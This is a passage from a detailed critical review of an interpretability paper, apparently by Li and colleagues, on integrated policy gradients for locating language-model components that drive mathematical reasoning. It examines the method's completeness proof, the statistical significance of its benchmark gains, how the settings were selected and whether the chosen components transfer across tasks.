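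$$\frac{dJ}{d\gamma}\Big|_{\gamma=1}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{i\in P}h_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,A(\tau)\Big]$$

This is the plain policy gradient multiplied by the activation, which corresponds to the last of the ten steps. In theory it should be the better guide for a factor such as 1.1, because the other nine steps describe a model with weaker activations than the real one. But Li and colleagues found that the path average selected better components. Averaging may help simply because gradients at a single point can be noisy.

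### Sparse features and the error term

For sparse features, the program first passes the residual-stream vector $z$ through a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-Math keeps the 32 strongest features at each token and sets the others to zero. Li and colleagues trained it for seven hours on that model's activations as it processed OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code.

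The part of $z$ that the features leave unexplained is the error term $\epsilon$:

$$z=W_{dec}f+b+\epsilon$$

Without it, the model's accuracy might fall before anyone had changed a feature. If the program multiplies the strength $f_i$ of one feature by $\gamma$ and puts the vector together again, everything else cancels:

$$z'=z+(\gamma-1)\,f_i\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. With $\gamma=1.8$, the model gets an extra 0.8 times the feature's current contribution. With $\gamma=1$, nothing changes. At a token where the feature is inactive, $f_i$ is zero and the intervention does nothing, however large the factor. Scaling a coordinate, by contrast, affects practically every token.

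The gradient with respect to a feature follows from the chain rule. It is the slope of the log-probability in the direction $d_i$:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta}{\partial f_i}=d_i\cdot\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta}{\partial z}$$

The score multiplies this by the feature's strength, so at most 32 features can have a nonzero score at a given token. A feature that would have helped but stayed inactive scores zero, so IPG can find features the model relied on but not ones it should have used.

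### Why zero?

Zero is a natural reference value for a sparse feature, which is absent from most tokens. The choice is less obvious for a coordinate of the residual stream, which may rarely be near zero when the model runs normally. Li and colleagues compared zero with the mean activation over the training set and with random Gaussian noise on GSM8K. Strengthening the selected components raised accuracy from 82.41% to 84.60% with zero as the reference, 84.45% with the mean and 84.00% with noise. The gap between zero and noise is about 8 of the 1,319 test problems, too few to show that zero is a better reference than noise.

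Suppressing the components chosen with zero or the mean as the reference value lowered accuracy to 10.69% in one case and 21.15% in the other, while suppressing those chosen with noise left it at 78.16%. With noise as the reference, the distance $h-h'$ contains a random number unrelated to the component, so the ranking is partly random. The results for zero and the mean are much closer to each other than to the result for noise, which supports the conclusion that IPG isn't very sensitive to the choice between reasonable reference values.

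### What the scores add up to

Li and colleagues give a proof that IPG shares the completeness of integrated gradients, so that its scores add up to the total change in accuracy. Let $J(\alpha)$ be the accuracy of the model with its activations scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of their actual values. The total change is the integral of the slope of $J$, and the slope is a sum over components:

$$J(1)-J(0)=\int_0^1\frac{dJ}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha=\sum_i \mathrm{IPG}_i$$

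This would give the scores a clear meaning. If all 1,536 coordinates are zero at every position, including those of the question, the layers above receive no information about the text. The model could then answer correctly only by luck, so $J(0)$ would be close to zero. On a problem that the intact model solves 70% of the time, the scores would add up to about 0.7, and a component with a score of 0.07 would account for a tenth of the model's accuracy.

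The proof samples rollouts from the interpolated network at each point of the path, because the slope of the accuracy at $\alpha=0.5$, for example, is an average over the solutions that the half-strength network generates. The formulas for the experiments sample from $\pi_\theta$, the original model, and the GRPO version uses the same three or five rollouts at every step. Li and colleagues have described their formula as a Monte Carlo estimator of the quantity in the proof, but with fixed rollouts it estimates a different quantity.

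It is possible to work out what, although the following derivation isn't in their paper. It assumes that the program collects the gradient by every route through the network. Write $\pi_\alpha(\tau)$ for the probability of a rollout under the scaled network, so that $\pi_1$ is the original model and $\pi_0$ the reference network. With the text held fixed, the log-probability is an ordinary function of the activations, and completeness holds for it:

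$$\sum_{t,i}h_{t,i}\int_0^1\frac{\partial\log\pi_\alpha(\tau)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,d\alpha=\log\pi_1(\tau)-\log\pi_0(\tau)$$

The advantage of a fixed rollout doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so it only multiplies both sides. Averaging over the original model's rollouts then gives the sum of the scores:

$$\sum_i\mathrm{IPG}_i^{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_1}\Big[A(\tau)\,\log\frac{\pi_1(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big]$$

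This is an advantage-weighted difference in log-likelihood. If rewards are 1 or 0, $J$ is the accuracy of the original model and the advantage is the reward minus $J$, the expression becomes

$$J(1-J)\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\,\Big|\,\text{right}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\,\Big|\,\text{wrong}\Big]\Big)$$

The scores then measure how much more the components raise the probability of the model's right solutions than of its wrong ones. Ranking components by these scores is still sensible, but their total is no longer in units of accuracy.

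### The two-step example again

In the two-step example, the accuracy was $J(h)=0.3+0.6\,\sigma(h)$, which is 0.739 at the component's actual value of 1. With $h=0$, good and bad steps are equally likely and the accuracy is 0.6. Setting the component to zero therefore lowers the accuracy by $0.739-0.6=0.139$. A complete method should give the component this score, since it is the only one.

At each point on the path, the two versions of IPG compute different slopes:

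| Fraction $\alpha$ of actual value | Probability of a good step | Slope with resampled rollouts | Slope with fixed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Average over the path | | 0.139 | 0.118 |

Resampling rollouts along the path recovers the full effect of the ablation. With ten steps, the result is 0.137 rather than 0.139 because the formula evaluates each tenth of the path at its upper end. With fixed rollouts, the slope at every point on the path equals the plain policy gradient, so integrating gives the same score.

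At fraction $\alpha$, the slopes of the two log-probabilities are $1-\sigma(\alpha)$ for the good step and $-\sigma(\alpha)$ for the bad one. Both fall as $\alpha$ rises, but they always differ by 1, because the log-odds of a good step are $h$. The part that changes, $-\sigma(\alpha)$, is common to both steps, so the formula multiplies it by the average advantage, which is zero. Only the constant difference contributes to the result, which is therefore 0.118 at every $\alpha$.

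In a real model the log-odds aren't a linear function of the activations, so integrating with fixed rollouts can help. Suppose the log-odds in the example rise with $h$ up to 1 and then stay flat, and the component's actual value is 2. The plain gradient at 2 is zero. Along the path from 0 to 2, the log-odds have a slope of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Fixed rollouts give $2\times\tfrac12\times0.118=0.118$, and resampled ones again give the true 0.139. Integrating with fixed rollouts therefore handles a response that flattens out inside the network, which is the problem integrated gradients was designed for, but it misses the change in how often the model writes each kind of solution.

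GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks completeness even with resampled rollouts, because each point on the path then has its own divisor. For very large groups, the total in the original example would be 0.296 instead of 0.139. Subtracting the mean without dividing would avoid this.

### When wrong solutions are longer

Fixed rollouts can also make the scores depend on the text's length. At the original model's own activations, the slope of the next token's log-probability averages to zero whatever the text so far, which justified subtracting an average reward. This fails elsewhere on the path because the rollouts no longer come from the network whose log-probability the program differentiates. Shrinking the whole layer makes almost every token of a fluent solution less likely, so the slopes that used to cancel now add up as the text gets longer.

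In an invented example, suppose the original model makes each token about 3,000 times as likely as the blank reference network does, so each token adds 8 to the log ratio. Suppose also that the model is right half the time, and its right solutions take 500 tokens and its wrong ones 600. The log ratios are then 4,000 and 4,800, and the scores add up to $0.25\times(4{,}000-4{,}800)=-200$. Accuracy actually falls by about 0.5 from the original model to the reference network.

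A component that makes fluent text slightly more likely at every token gets a negative score when wrong solutions are longer and a positive one when right solutions are longer, even if it has nothing to do with the mathematics. How much this affects the rankings depends on how right and wrong solutions differ in length on each benchmark. Dividing each rollout's total by its number of tokens would reduce the effect, and comparing the resulting rankings with the original ones would show how strong it was.

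### Could the rollouts match the theory?

Sampling new rollouts at each of the ten steps would match the proof, but it would take 30 or 50 rollouts per question instead of 3 or 5. It would also work poorly at the lower end of the path. A network at a tenth of its normal strength may write only nonsense, so every rollout would be wrong and every advantage would be zero. The accuracy would stay near zero for much of the path and then climb, perhaps steeply. If it rose from 0 to 0.8 as $\alpha$ went from 0.62 to 0.68, the steps at 0.6 and 0.7 would fall on either side of the rise, and the scores would add up to far too little.

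Another option is to keep the fixed rollouts and weight each one by $\pi_\alpha(\tau)/\pi_1(\tau)$, the ratio of its probability under the scaled network to its probability under the original. In the two-step example at $\alpha=0$, rollouts with a good first step get a weight of 0.68, and those with a bad first step get 1.86. The weighted slope is 0.150, exactly as with resampling. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when a model trains on rollouts from an older version of itself. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask which weights make the gradient exact in that setting, for training objectives that also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model.

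Such weights work best when the two networks are similar, because a rollout's weight is a product over its tokens. If the scaled network makes each token just 10% less likely, a 550-token solution gets a weight of $0.9^{550}$, or about $7\times10^{-26}$. The few rollouts with larger weights then dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues use clipping in their training objective, which keeps the weights between limits close to 1. This controls the noise but makes the estimate inexact, and near the bottom of IPG's path almost every weight would hit the limit.

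### Credit for later tokens

The variation on the two-step example showed that an activation can also affect later tokens through attention. Li and colleagues give two expressions, and whether IPG counts this influence depends on which one the program implements. Their definition of the score and their algorithm use the same-position version, which leaves the influence out because it pairs the log-probability of token $t$ only with the activation at token $t$. The last line of their completeness proof counts it, because it differentiates $\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$, the log-probability of the whole rollout, which includes every later token.

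In the second version, the slope for a component at token $t$ is

$$\sum_{u\ge t}\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi_\theta(a_u\mid s_u)$$

A 550-token solution has 550 terms with $u=t$ and 150,975 with $u>t$. Most of the $u>t$ terms are probably tiny, since a typical attention head gives little weight to most earlier positions. But the exceptions may be the interesting ones, such as those for a value the model computes in its third line and uses in its last.

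The second version is easier to implement because a single backpropagation through the whole text produces it. The same-position version would require a programmer to block the gradient wherever an attention head reads an earlier position, or to backpropagate separately for each token. The experiments therefore quite likely included the attention routes.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 28 layers, so an activation in layer 26 can reach later tokens through only one or two layers of attention heads, while an activation in layer 20 can reach them through several. The two versions should therefore agree more closely in later layers.

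They differ most in how they treat the question's tokens. The model doesn't write those tokens, so the sum over written tokens gives no credit to activations at their positions, except the last one, which produces the first token of the answer. In the lemon problem, whether the answer is 12 or 13 depends on the phrase "starts earning money". A component that responds to this phrase when the model reads it can influence the solution only through attention. The same-position formula leaves out that influence, though it would still credit the component for any effect it has later, while the model writes.

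The same-position version also has its own kind of completeness with fixed rollouts. Read literally, the formula shrinks only the activation at token $t$ and leaves the earlier ones intact. The sum of the scores then compares each token's log-probability with its value when the model loses the current position's vector but can still read all the earlier ones through attention. This disturbs the model much less than blanking the whole layer, and it could produce a different ranking.

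Some methods for training language models rely mainly on attention between tokens to assign credit. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* introduces FlowTracer, which builds a graph with tokens as nodes and capacities based on attention weights, traces the flow of information towards the answer, and uses that flow to assign credit to each token. Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not whether the information made the answer right. A gradient along the same routes, weighted by the advantage, would take the outcome into account.

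Li and colleagues plan to release their code once the paper is accepted. The code would show whether the gradient runs through attention and whether the program samples new rollouts along the path.

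## Does strengthening the selected components improve answers?

If IPG's scores are right, multiplying the top components by a factor slightly above 1 should produce more right answers. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta. The four benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 test problems), MATH-500 (500 problems), AIME 2024 (30 questions from a hard American school competition), and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each).

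The prompts contained no worked examples, and each model generated one solution per question using greedy decoding. Li and colleagues intervened in layers 20 to 26 of Qwen2.5-Math and layers 22 to 28 of Llama. Where they specify the layer behind a result, they name only one.

They compared IPG with five other ways of choosing what to strengthen. One picked random coordinates, and another picked the coordinates with the highest activations. Two started from words: Rai and Yao's reasoning neurons, adapted to the residual stream, and the sparse features with the highest ReasonScores. The fifth was a control vector, a direction added to the residual stream, derived from the contrast between worked solutions that the model got right and strings of 75 random letters.

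The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best rival" is the highest score among the last four of these methods.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Random coordinates | Best rival | IPG, coordinates | IPG, sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 82.41 | 82.86 | 83.85 (control vector) | 84.61 | 84.76 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 63.00 | 63.20 | 64.00 (ReasonScore) | 65.80 | 66.00 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 16.67 | 20.00 (most active) | 20.00 | 20.00 |
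| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 24.75 | 26.77 | 28.78 (control vector) | 33.33 | 35.35 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 85.89 | 86.20 | 86.28 (ReasonScore) | 86.81 | 87.41 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 41.80 | 41.40 | 43.00 (most active) | 42.40 | 44.00 |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 (most active) | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| Llama, GPQA-Diamond | 23.23 | 27.78 | 28.78 (control vector) | 27.27 | 29.80 |

Both versions of IPG beat the original model in every row. With sparse features, IPG beats or equals every other method. With coordinates, the results depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-Math, IPG scores highest on three benchmarks and ties on AIME with the method that strengthens the most active coordinates. On Llama, it scores highest only on GSM8K, and strengthening random coordinates works slightly better than IPG on GPQA.

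In some hand-picked published solutions, strengthening the selected components improved the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In one GSM8K problem, John earns 2,000 dollars a week and wins an award on the first day of the year, worth 5,000 dollars plus a 5% raise. Qwen2.5-Math left out the raise and answered 109,000. With one sparse feature strengthened by a factor of 1.8, it added a step for the raise and reached the correct answer, 114,200. Another problem asks for the probability of getting a shaken can of soda. The original model wrongly subtracted the shaken cans from the total. It counted 5 cans instead of 8, with 2 of them shaken, and answered 40%. With 5% of a layer's coordinates strengthened by a factor of 1.1, it counted shaken and unshaken cans separately and reached the correct answer, 25%.

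Li and colleagues also applied IPG to a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Strengthening the coordinates IPG selected raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.0% on MATH-500 (12 more problems), from 33.33% to 40.00% on AIME (2 more) and from 27.27% to 34.34% on GPQA (14 more). The comparison has no random control, which matters because strengthening random coordinates in Llama added 9 problems on GPQA.

### How large are the gains?

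The benchmarks differ so much in size that percentages are hard to compare. The next table gives the Qwen2.5-Math results for coordinates as the number of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Original model solved | Extra with random coordinates | Extra with IPG | Standard error of original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,087 of 1,319 | 6 | 29 | 14 problems (1.0 points) |
| MATH-500 | 315 of 500 | 1 | 14 | 11 problems (2.2 points) |
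| AIME 2024 | 3 of 30 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 problems (5.5 points) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49 of 198 | 4 | 17 | 6 problems (3.1 points) |

The standard error treats a benchmark as a random sample from a large pool of similar questions. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the binomial formula is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the original and strengthened models had answered separate samples, the standard error of each gain would include the noise in both scores. The four gains would then be 1.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.9 standard errors, all below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

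This is too harsh, because both versions answered the same questions, so neither had the luck of drawing easier ones. The uncertainty in the gain then depends on how many answers changed. If $b$ answers went from wrong to right and $c$ from right to wrong, the gain in standard errors is roughly

$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

On MATH-500, gaining 14 right answers and losing none would give a z-score of 3.7, which is strong evidence of improvement. Gaining 40 and losing 26 would produce the same net gain but a z-score of 1.7. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these cases.

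The gain of 29 on GSM8K passes the significance threshold if no more than 218 answers changed, about one in six. That seems likely for a mild intervention on a benchmark where the model is usually right, so taken by itself this is probably a real effect. On GPQA the limit is 75 answers. A model that guessed at random among four options both before and after the intervention would change about 74 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, so this gain is borderline. The AIME result would be unconvincing under any pattern of changes. Even if the model gained three answers and lost none, all three changes would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

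Similar gains from other methods have turned out to be within the range of random variation. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which tokens the model samples. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, and scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another small competition benchmark. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. They also retested several models that others had improved by reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The improvements on AIME fell within the range of scores that the starting model got from different seeds.

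Li and colleagues use greedy decoding, which has no seed, so they avoid this source of variation. But greedy decoding gives only one solution per question, and that solution can depend on a near-tie between two words. Suppose the model gives "at least" a probability of 0.51 and "more than" 0.49 in the lemon problem. Even a small disturbance could reverse the order, and about half of all disturbances would shift the probabilities in the direction needed to do so. This may be how strengthening random coordinates led the model to solve two more AIME problems. A model's greedy score is therefore like one draw from the scores of many nearly identical models, and repeating the run doesn't show how much those scores vary.

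Hardware can change a score too. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Their tests used sampling, but small numerical differences between machines could also change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two are nearly tied.

In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues report 95% intervals but don't explain how they computed them. Rerunning a deterministic model would give an interval of zero width, so the intervals must measure something else. They could come from resampling the test questions, which would measure roughly what the binomial formula does. Or they could come from repeating the attribution with new random rollouts, which would show whether IPG keeps finding equally useful components. Either would be informative, but readers need to know which was used. Neither would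 account for the effect of choosing the best settings.

### How did Li and colleagues choose their settings?

An IPG intervention requires choosing a layer, a number of components and a scaling factor. A researcher who tries many combinations on the test questions and reports the best result will overstate the gain, because the best score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose a useless intervention changes the GPQA score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher tried all 35 combinations of seven layers and five scaling factors, and the results were independent, the best would beat the original model by about 4 points on average. In practice, neighbouring settings give similar results, so the effect would be smaller.

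Li and colleagues describe no separate set of questions for choosing the layer or the factor. Their own sensitivity tests suggest that they picked at least some settings by test accuracy. On GSM8K they varied the number of components:

| Components strengthened | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 82.94 | 83.85 | 83.78 | 83.85 | 84.60 | 84.15 |

The best of these six results matches the 84.61% in the main comparison, apart from rounding. For sparse features, autoencoders that kept 8, 32 or 64 active features gave 84.38%, 84.76% and 83.70%, and the best of these also matches the main comparison. Another graph shows the effect of the number of features on accuracy. Its axis is labelled "Max Accuracy", which presumably means the highest accuracy over several scaling factors.

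These tests are also evidence that the effect exists, since accuracy exceeded the original 82.41% with all six numbers of components. The average gain was 1.4 points, or 19 problems, compared with 29 problems for the best result, 84.61%. Another test varied the number of questions used for attribution from 1 to 500. Accuracy ranged from 82.79% to 83.55%, always above the original model's but at least a point below 84.61%. The paper says that all other settings in this test followed the main experiments, which leaves this gap unexplained. The result with 500 questions, 83.55%, was also lower than the control vector's 83.85%.

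The comparison may have put the random control at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues averaged the control's results over several seeds. If they reported only the best setting for IPG, it would score higher even if the two kinds of component were equally useful. A fair comparison would run the same search over layers and factors for random coordinates and report their best result.

The test questions may also have helped to choose the components, since attribution can use a whole benchmark. Li and colleagues report which components IPG selected on each of the four benchmarks. GSM8K has thousands of separate training problems, but AIME 2024 has only its 30 questions, and Li and colleagues mention no substitutes. If IPG chose components using the scores on those 30 questions, and the intervention was then tested on the same 30, the answer key influenced the result. The control vector used 30%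 of each dataset's samples, so it may have had a similar advantage. Splitting each benchmark in half would remove both problems, with one half used to choose the components, the layer and the factor, and the other used to measure the gain.

### Correct answers or a reward model?

IPG's main attraction is that it needs only a right-or-wrong mark. Yet the strongest results in the main comparison seem to depend on Skywork, the reward model that grades whole solutions. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5-Math, intervening in layer 24. They also tested three established attribution methods.

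Li and colleagues applied three attribution methods to the log-probability of the answer in frozen solutions: integrated gradients, Neuron Shapley, and AttnLRP. Neuron Shapley estimates how much a neuron adds on average to many different combinations of other neurons. AttnLRP starts from the model's output and passes shares of it back through the layers, with special rules for attention. The table collects the results.

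| Method (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.41 | 63.00 | 10.00 | 24.75 |
| Random coordinates | 82.86 | 63.20 | 16.67 | 26.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.94 | 64.40 | 13.33 | 29.29 |
| AttnLRP | 83.62 | 64.00 | 16.67 | 28.28 |
| Neuron Shapley | 83.47 | 64.80 | 13.33 | 30.30 |
| IPG, correctness reward | 84.15 | 64.20 | 20.00 | 26.77 |
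| IPG, reward model | 84.60 | 65.80 | 16.67 | 33.33 |
| IPG, main comparison | 84.61 | 65.80 | 20.00 | 33.33 |

With the correctness reward, IPG scores 26.77% on GPQA, the same as random coordinates. With the reward model, it scores 33.33%. The 35.35% in the main comparison comes from sparse features, so it differs from the 26.77% result in both component and reward. On MATH-500, IPG solves 6 extra problems with the correctness reward and 14 with the reward model. The correctness reward does better only on AIME, by one problem.

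The last row of the table is also odd because it matches the reward-model row on three benchmarks but has an AIME score of 20.00% instead of 16.67%. That score must come from different settings, perhaps the correctness reward or another layer. If Li and colleagues took the better of two rewards for each benchmark, that was another choice that favoured IPG.

It makes sense that right-or-wrong marks would fail on GPQA, because the original model's score of 24.75% is what guessing among four options would produce. If it does guess, a rollout that earns a 1 was lucky, and its reasoning may be no better than that of a rollout that earns a 0. IPG would then be searching for the causes of lucky guesses. Many groups of rollouts would also provide no signal. If three rollouts each have a one-in-four chance of success, all three get the same mark 44% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. On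 AIME, three rollouts that each succeed 10% of the time would all fail 73% of the time. A reward model gives different scores even when all the solutions are wrong, so it nearly always provides a signal.

But this signal comes from a network with five times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math, and it may favour components that make a solution look good. Strengthening the selected components evidently produced more right answers on GPQA. That is useful for steering the model, but it doesn't show that the final mark was enough to find them.

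The reward also complicates the comparison with the three attribution methods. Li and colleagues used the same selection and intervention procedure for all the methods, and IPG did best on every benchmark. It beat the best of the three by 13 problems on GSM8K, 5 on MATH-500, 1 on AIME and 6 on GPQA. But the methods also explain different quantities, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The main IPG result on GPQA matches the one with the reward model, while the other methods used only the log-probability of the answer. With the correctness reward, IPG still leads on GSM8K and AIME, but it falls behind all three methods on GPQA and behind integrated gradients and Neuron Shapley on MATH-500.

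Strengthening the components selected by attribution with frozen text raised accuracy on all four benchmarks, even though this method ignores any influence the components have on the choice of words. Either those components also help with the reasoning, or the gains come from something many different selections share. Testing Neuron Shapley with the same reward model as IPG would separate the effect of the reward from that of the policy gradient.

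Li and colleagues also compared IPG with the plain policy gradient, keeping everything else the same, to isolate the effect of the path average. On MATH-500, the model scored 64.6% with coordinates chosen by the plain gradient and 65.8% with those chosen by IPG, a difference of 6 problems. With sparse features, the scores were 64.4% and 66.0%. On AIME, IPG solved one more problem in both cases. All four comparisons favour the path average, but they share the same questions and the same model, so they are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. The differences are also similar in size to those between neighbouring settings.

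Li and colleagues also compared IPG with ReFT, a method that trains small changes to a model's internal representations. After training on 1,000 GSM8K problems, ReFT scored 62.47% on Qwen2.5-Math and 77.94% on Llama, well below the unmodified models. The researchers suggest that ReFT overfitted, needed more data, and learned to predict text rather than to reason. A method that lowers a model's score by 20 points is easy to beat, so this comparison adds little.

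### Why does the original model score so low?

Li and colleagues measured a starting score of 63.0% on MATH-500, well below what the model developers' own results suggest. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of around 80 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. That score is for a model that can run Python code, so the two aren't directly comparable. But running code raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter version only from 83.6 to 85.3. It may help a smaller model more, but it is unlikely to add 17 points.

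The limit on solution length could explain perhaps 10 points of the gap, but probably not all of it. Li and colleagues stopped Qwen2.5-Math after 2,048 tokens during evaluation, and a solution counts as wrong if it is cut off before reaching an answer. The model's solutions averaged 569 tokens. If 10% of them hit the limit, the rest averaged about 405 tokens, which is plausible. If 20% did, the rest averaged only about 200, which is short for competition problems.

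The prompt and the grader are other candidates. A grading program has to find the final answer in the text and treat equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and ½, as the same. If the prompt doesn't specify a format the program can read, it will mark some correct solutions wrong.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Li and colleagues used in other experiments, also starts low. They report 16.67% on AIME 2024, or 5 of the 30 problems, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues describe models clustering around 30% on this benchmark. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek itself sampled at a temperature of 0.6, allowed 32,768 tokens and averaged 64 runs, while Li and colleagues used greedy decoding. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy on all three of their benchmarks, and that changing the temperature alone could move a score by up to 15 points. The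 longest rollout limit that Li and colleagues list for any purpose is 8,192 tokens, a quarter of DeepSeek's, and a model that writes thousands of tokens on hard problems would often reach it before finishing.

A comparison in which both versions face the same conditions is still valid when the starting score is low, but the low score changes what a gain might mean. If many of the original model's failures come from truncation or formatting, an intervention can raise accuracy by making solutions shorter or tidier. The gap on MATH-500 is several times larger than IPG's gain of 2.8 points, so this effect could account for the whole gain. Counting the solutions that hit the limit, and those in which the grader found no answer, before and after the intervention would show whether it does. Repeating the test with the developers' prompt and a longer limit would show whether the intervention still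 helps when the model starts from its full accuracy.

### Controlling the length of the reasoning

To control how long the DeepSeek model reasons, Li and colleagues ranked its coordinates using the length-based reward. They then scaled the top 1%, about 15 coordinates, and measured length and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Scaling factor | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
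| Average tokens | 2,777 | 2,167 | 2,062 | 2,016 | 1,878 | 1,883 | 1,795 |
| Accuracy (%) | 73.16 | 77.56 | 77.56 | 77.56 | 78.85 | 77.26 | 78.92 |

The chains became 35% shorter between the weakest and the strongest setting. The decline is almost steady over seven settings, which is hard to explain by chance, and lucky answers affect a token count less than they affect accuracy. This is some of the better evidence that IPG can find components with a predictable effect on a whole rollout. A curve for 15 random coordinates would make the evidence stronger, since doubling any 15 numbers in the residual stream might also change how much the model writes.

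Li and colleagues define the reward as an increasing function of length, so strengthening the components with the highest scores should have made the chains longer, but it made them shorter. They also say that the reward can decrease with length to favour concise answers, and the experiment may have used that version. If it used the increasing one, the scores identified coordinates that affect length but gave the wrong sign for their effect.

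Accuracy rose as the chains became shorter. The model may have reasoned more efficiently, or it may have run into the token limit less often. The share of truncated chains at each setting would help distinguish these explanations.

When the reward was the number of reflective words, strengthening the selected components raised the average count on AIME by 37%, from 113.9 to 156.5 per problem, and accuracy from 16.67% to 20.00%. Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the additional reflection, but the gain is a single problem. In the safety experiment, they rewarded harmless responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Strengthening the selected components raised the share of harmless responses from 89.52% to 90.27%, while strengthening the most active coordinates raised it to 89.64%.

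## Do the same components serve other tasks and models?

If the selected components contribute to reasoning in general, strengthening them should also help with problems that weren't used to select them. Li and colleagues chose components on MATH-500 and strengthened them while Qwen2.5-Math solved GSM8K, then did the reverse. This removes one weakness of the main comparison, because the answers to the test questions can't have influenced which components IPG chose, though they may still have influenced the choice of layer and scaling factor.

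| Extra problems solved | Components chosen on the same benchmark | Components chosen on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, coordinates | 29 | 18 |
| GSM8K, sparse features | 31 | 22 |
| MATH-500, coordinates | 14 | 10 |
| MATH-500, sparse features | 15 | 7 |

Between about half and 70% of each gain remains after the transfer. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 83.78% with coordinates and 84.08% with sparse features. Under the same conditions, the control vector, the best of the rival methods, increased the number of correct answers by 13 on GSM8K and 3 on MATH-500. The average MATH-500 solution went from 569 tokens to 556 with coordinates and to 585 with sparse features. Accuracy rose in both cases, so shorter solutions that fit under the token limit can't explain the whole effect.

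Both benchmarks contain mathematics problems, and in both a program compares the final answer with a key. HumanEval is less similar, because it asks for short Python functions and the grader runs them. Strengthening components chosen on MATH-500 raised the HumanEval score from 11.58% to 21.34%, or from 19 to 35 of 164 tasks. Even if the strengthened model failed all 19 tasks it had solved before and solved 35 others, the net gain would be 2.2 standard errors. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, unless Li and colleagues picked the best of many settings.

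The intervention could have led the model to write runnable code more often without improving its algorithms. A model specialised in mathematics may surround its code with explanation, and HumanEval fails any answer that doesn't run. Counting the answers that ran before and after the intervention would distinguish more runnable code from better algorithms.

Components chosen on HumanEval barely changed the score on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. The score went from 21.14% to 22.72%, and guessing gives 20%. The percentages fit a test of 1,140 questions, on which a guesser's score has a standard error of 1.2 points. The original model scored within one standard error of guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how the components would affect a model that can do the task.

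### How much do the selected sets overlap?

Li and colleagues also compared the sets of coordinates that IPG chose on different benchmarks. They used the Dice coefficient, which is the number of shared members divided by the average size of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Two sets of 150 coordinates that share 100 have a coefficient of 0.67. Between pairs of the four benchmarks in the main comparison, the coefficient ranged from 0.50 (GSM8K and GPQA) to 0.69 (GSM8K and MATH-500), compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets. The selected sets probably each held about a tenth of the coordinates, since two random sets of that size share a tenth of their members on average. Li and colleagues conclude that IPG captures "task-agnostic reasoning structures".

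Random sets are too weak a baseline for that conclusion, because almost any systematic rule will pick similar coordinates on similar text. IPG multiplies a slope by an activation, so a coordinate with large values on all text will tend to get a large score, positive or negative, whatever the task. Transformers commonly have a few such coordinates. The method that strengthens the most active coordinates would probably also select overlapping sets, so its Dice values would be a better baseline. Another option is to shuffle the rewards among the rollouts and rank the coordinates again, to measure how much overlap remains when the rewards no longer track correctness.

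The GPQA result is another reason for doubt. Qwen2.5-Math scores no better than chance on GPQA, yet half the coordinates chosen on it also appear in the GSM8K set. Unless the reward model rewarded good reasoning in solutions with wrong answers, much of the overlap must come from something other than successful reasoning.

### Which layers hold the components?

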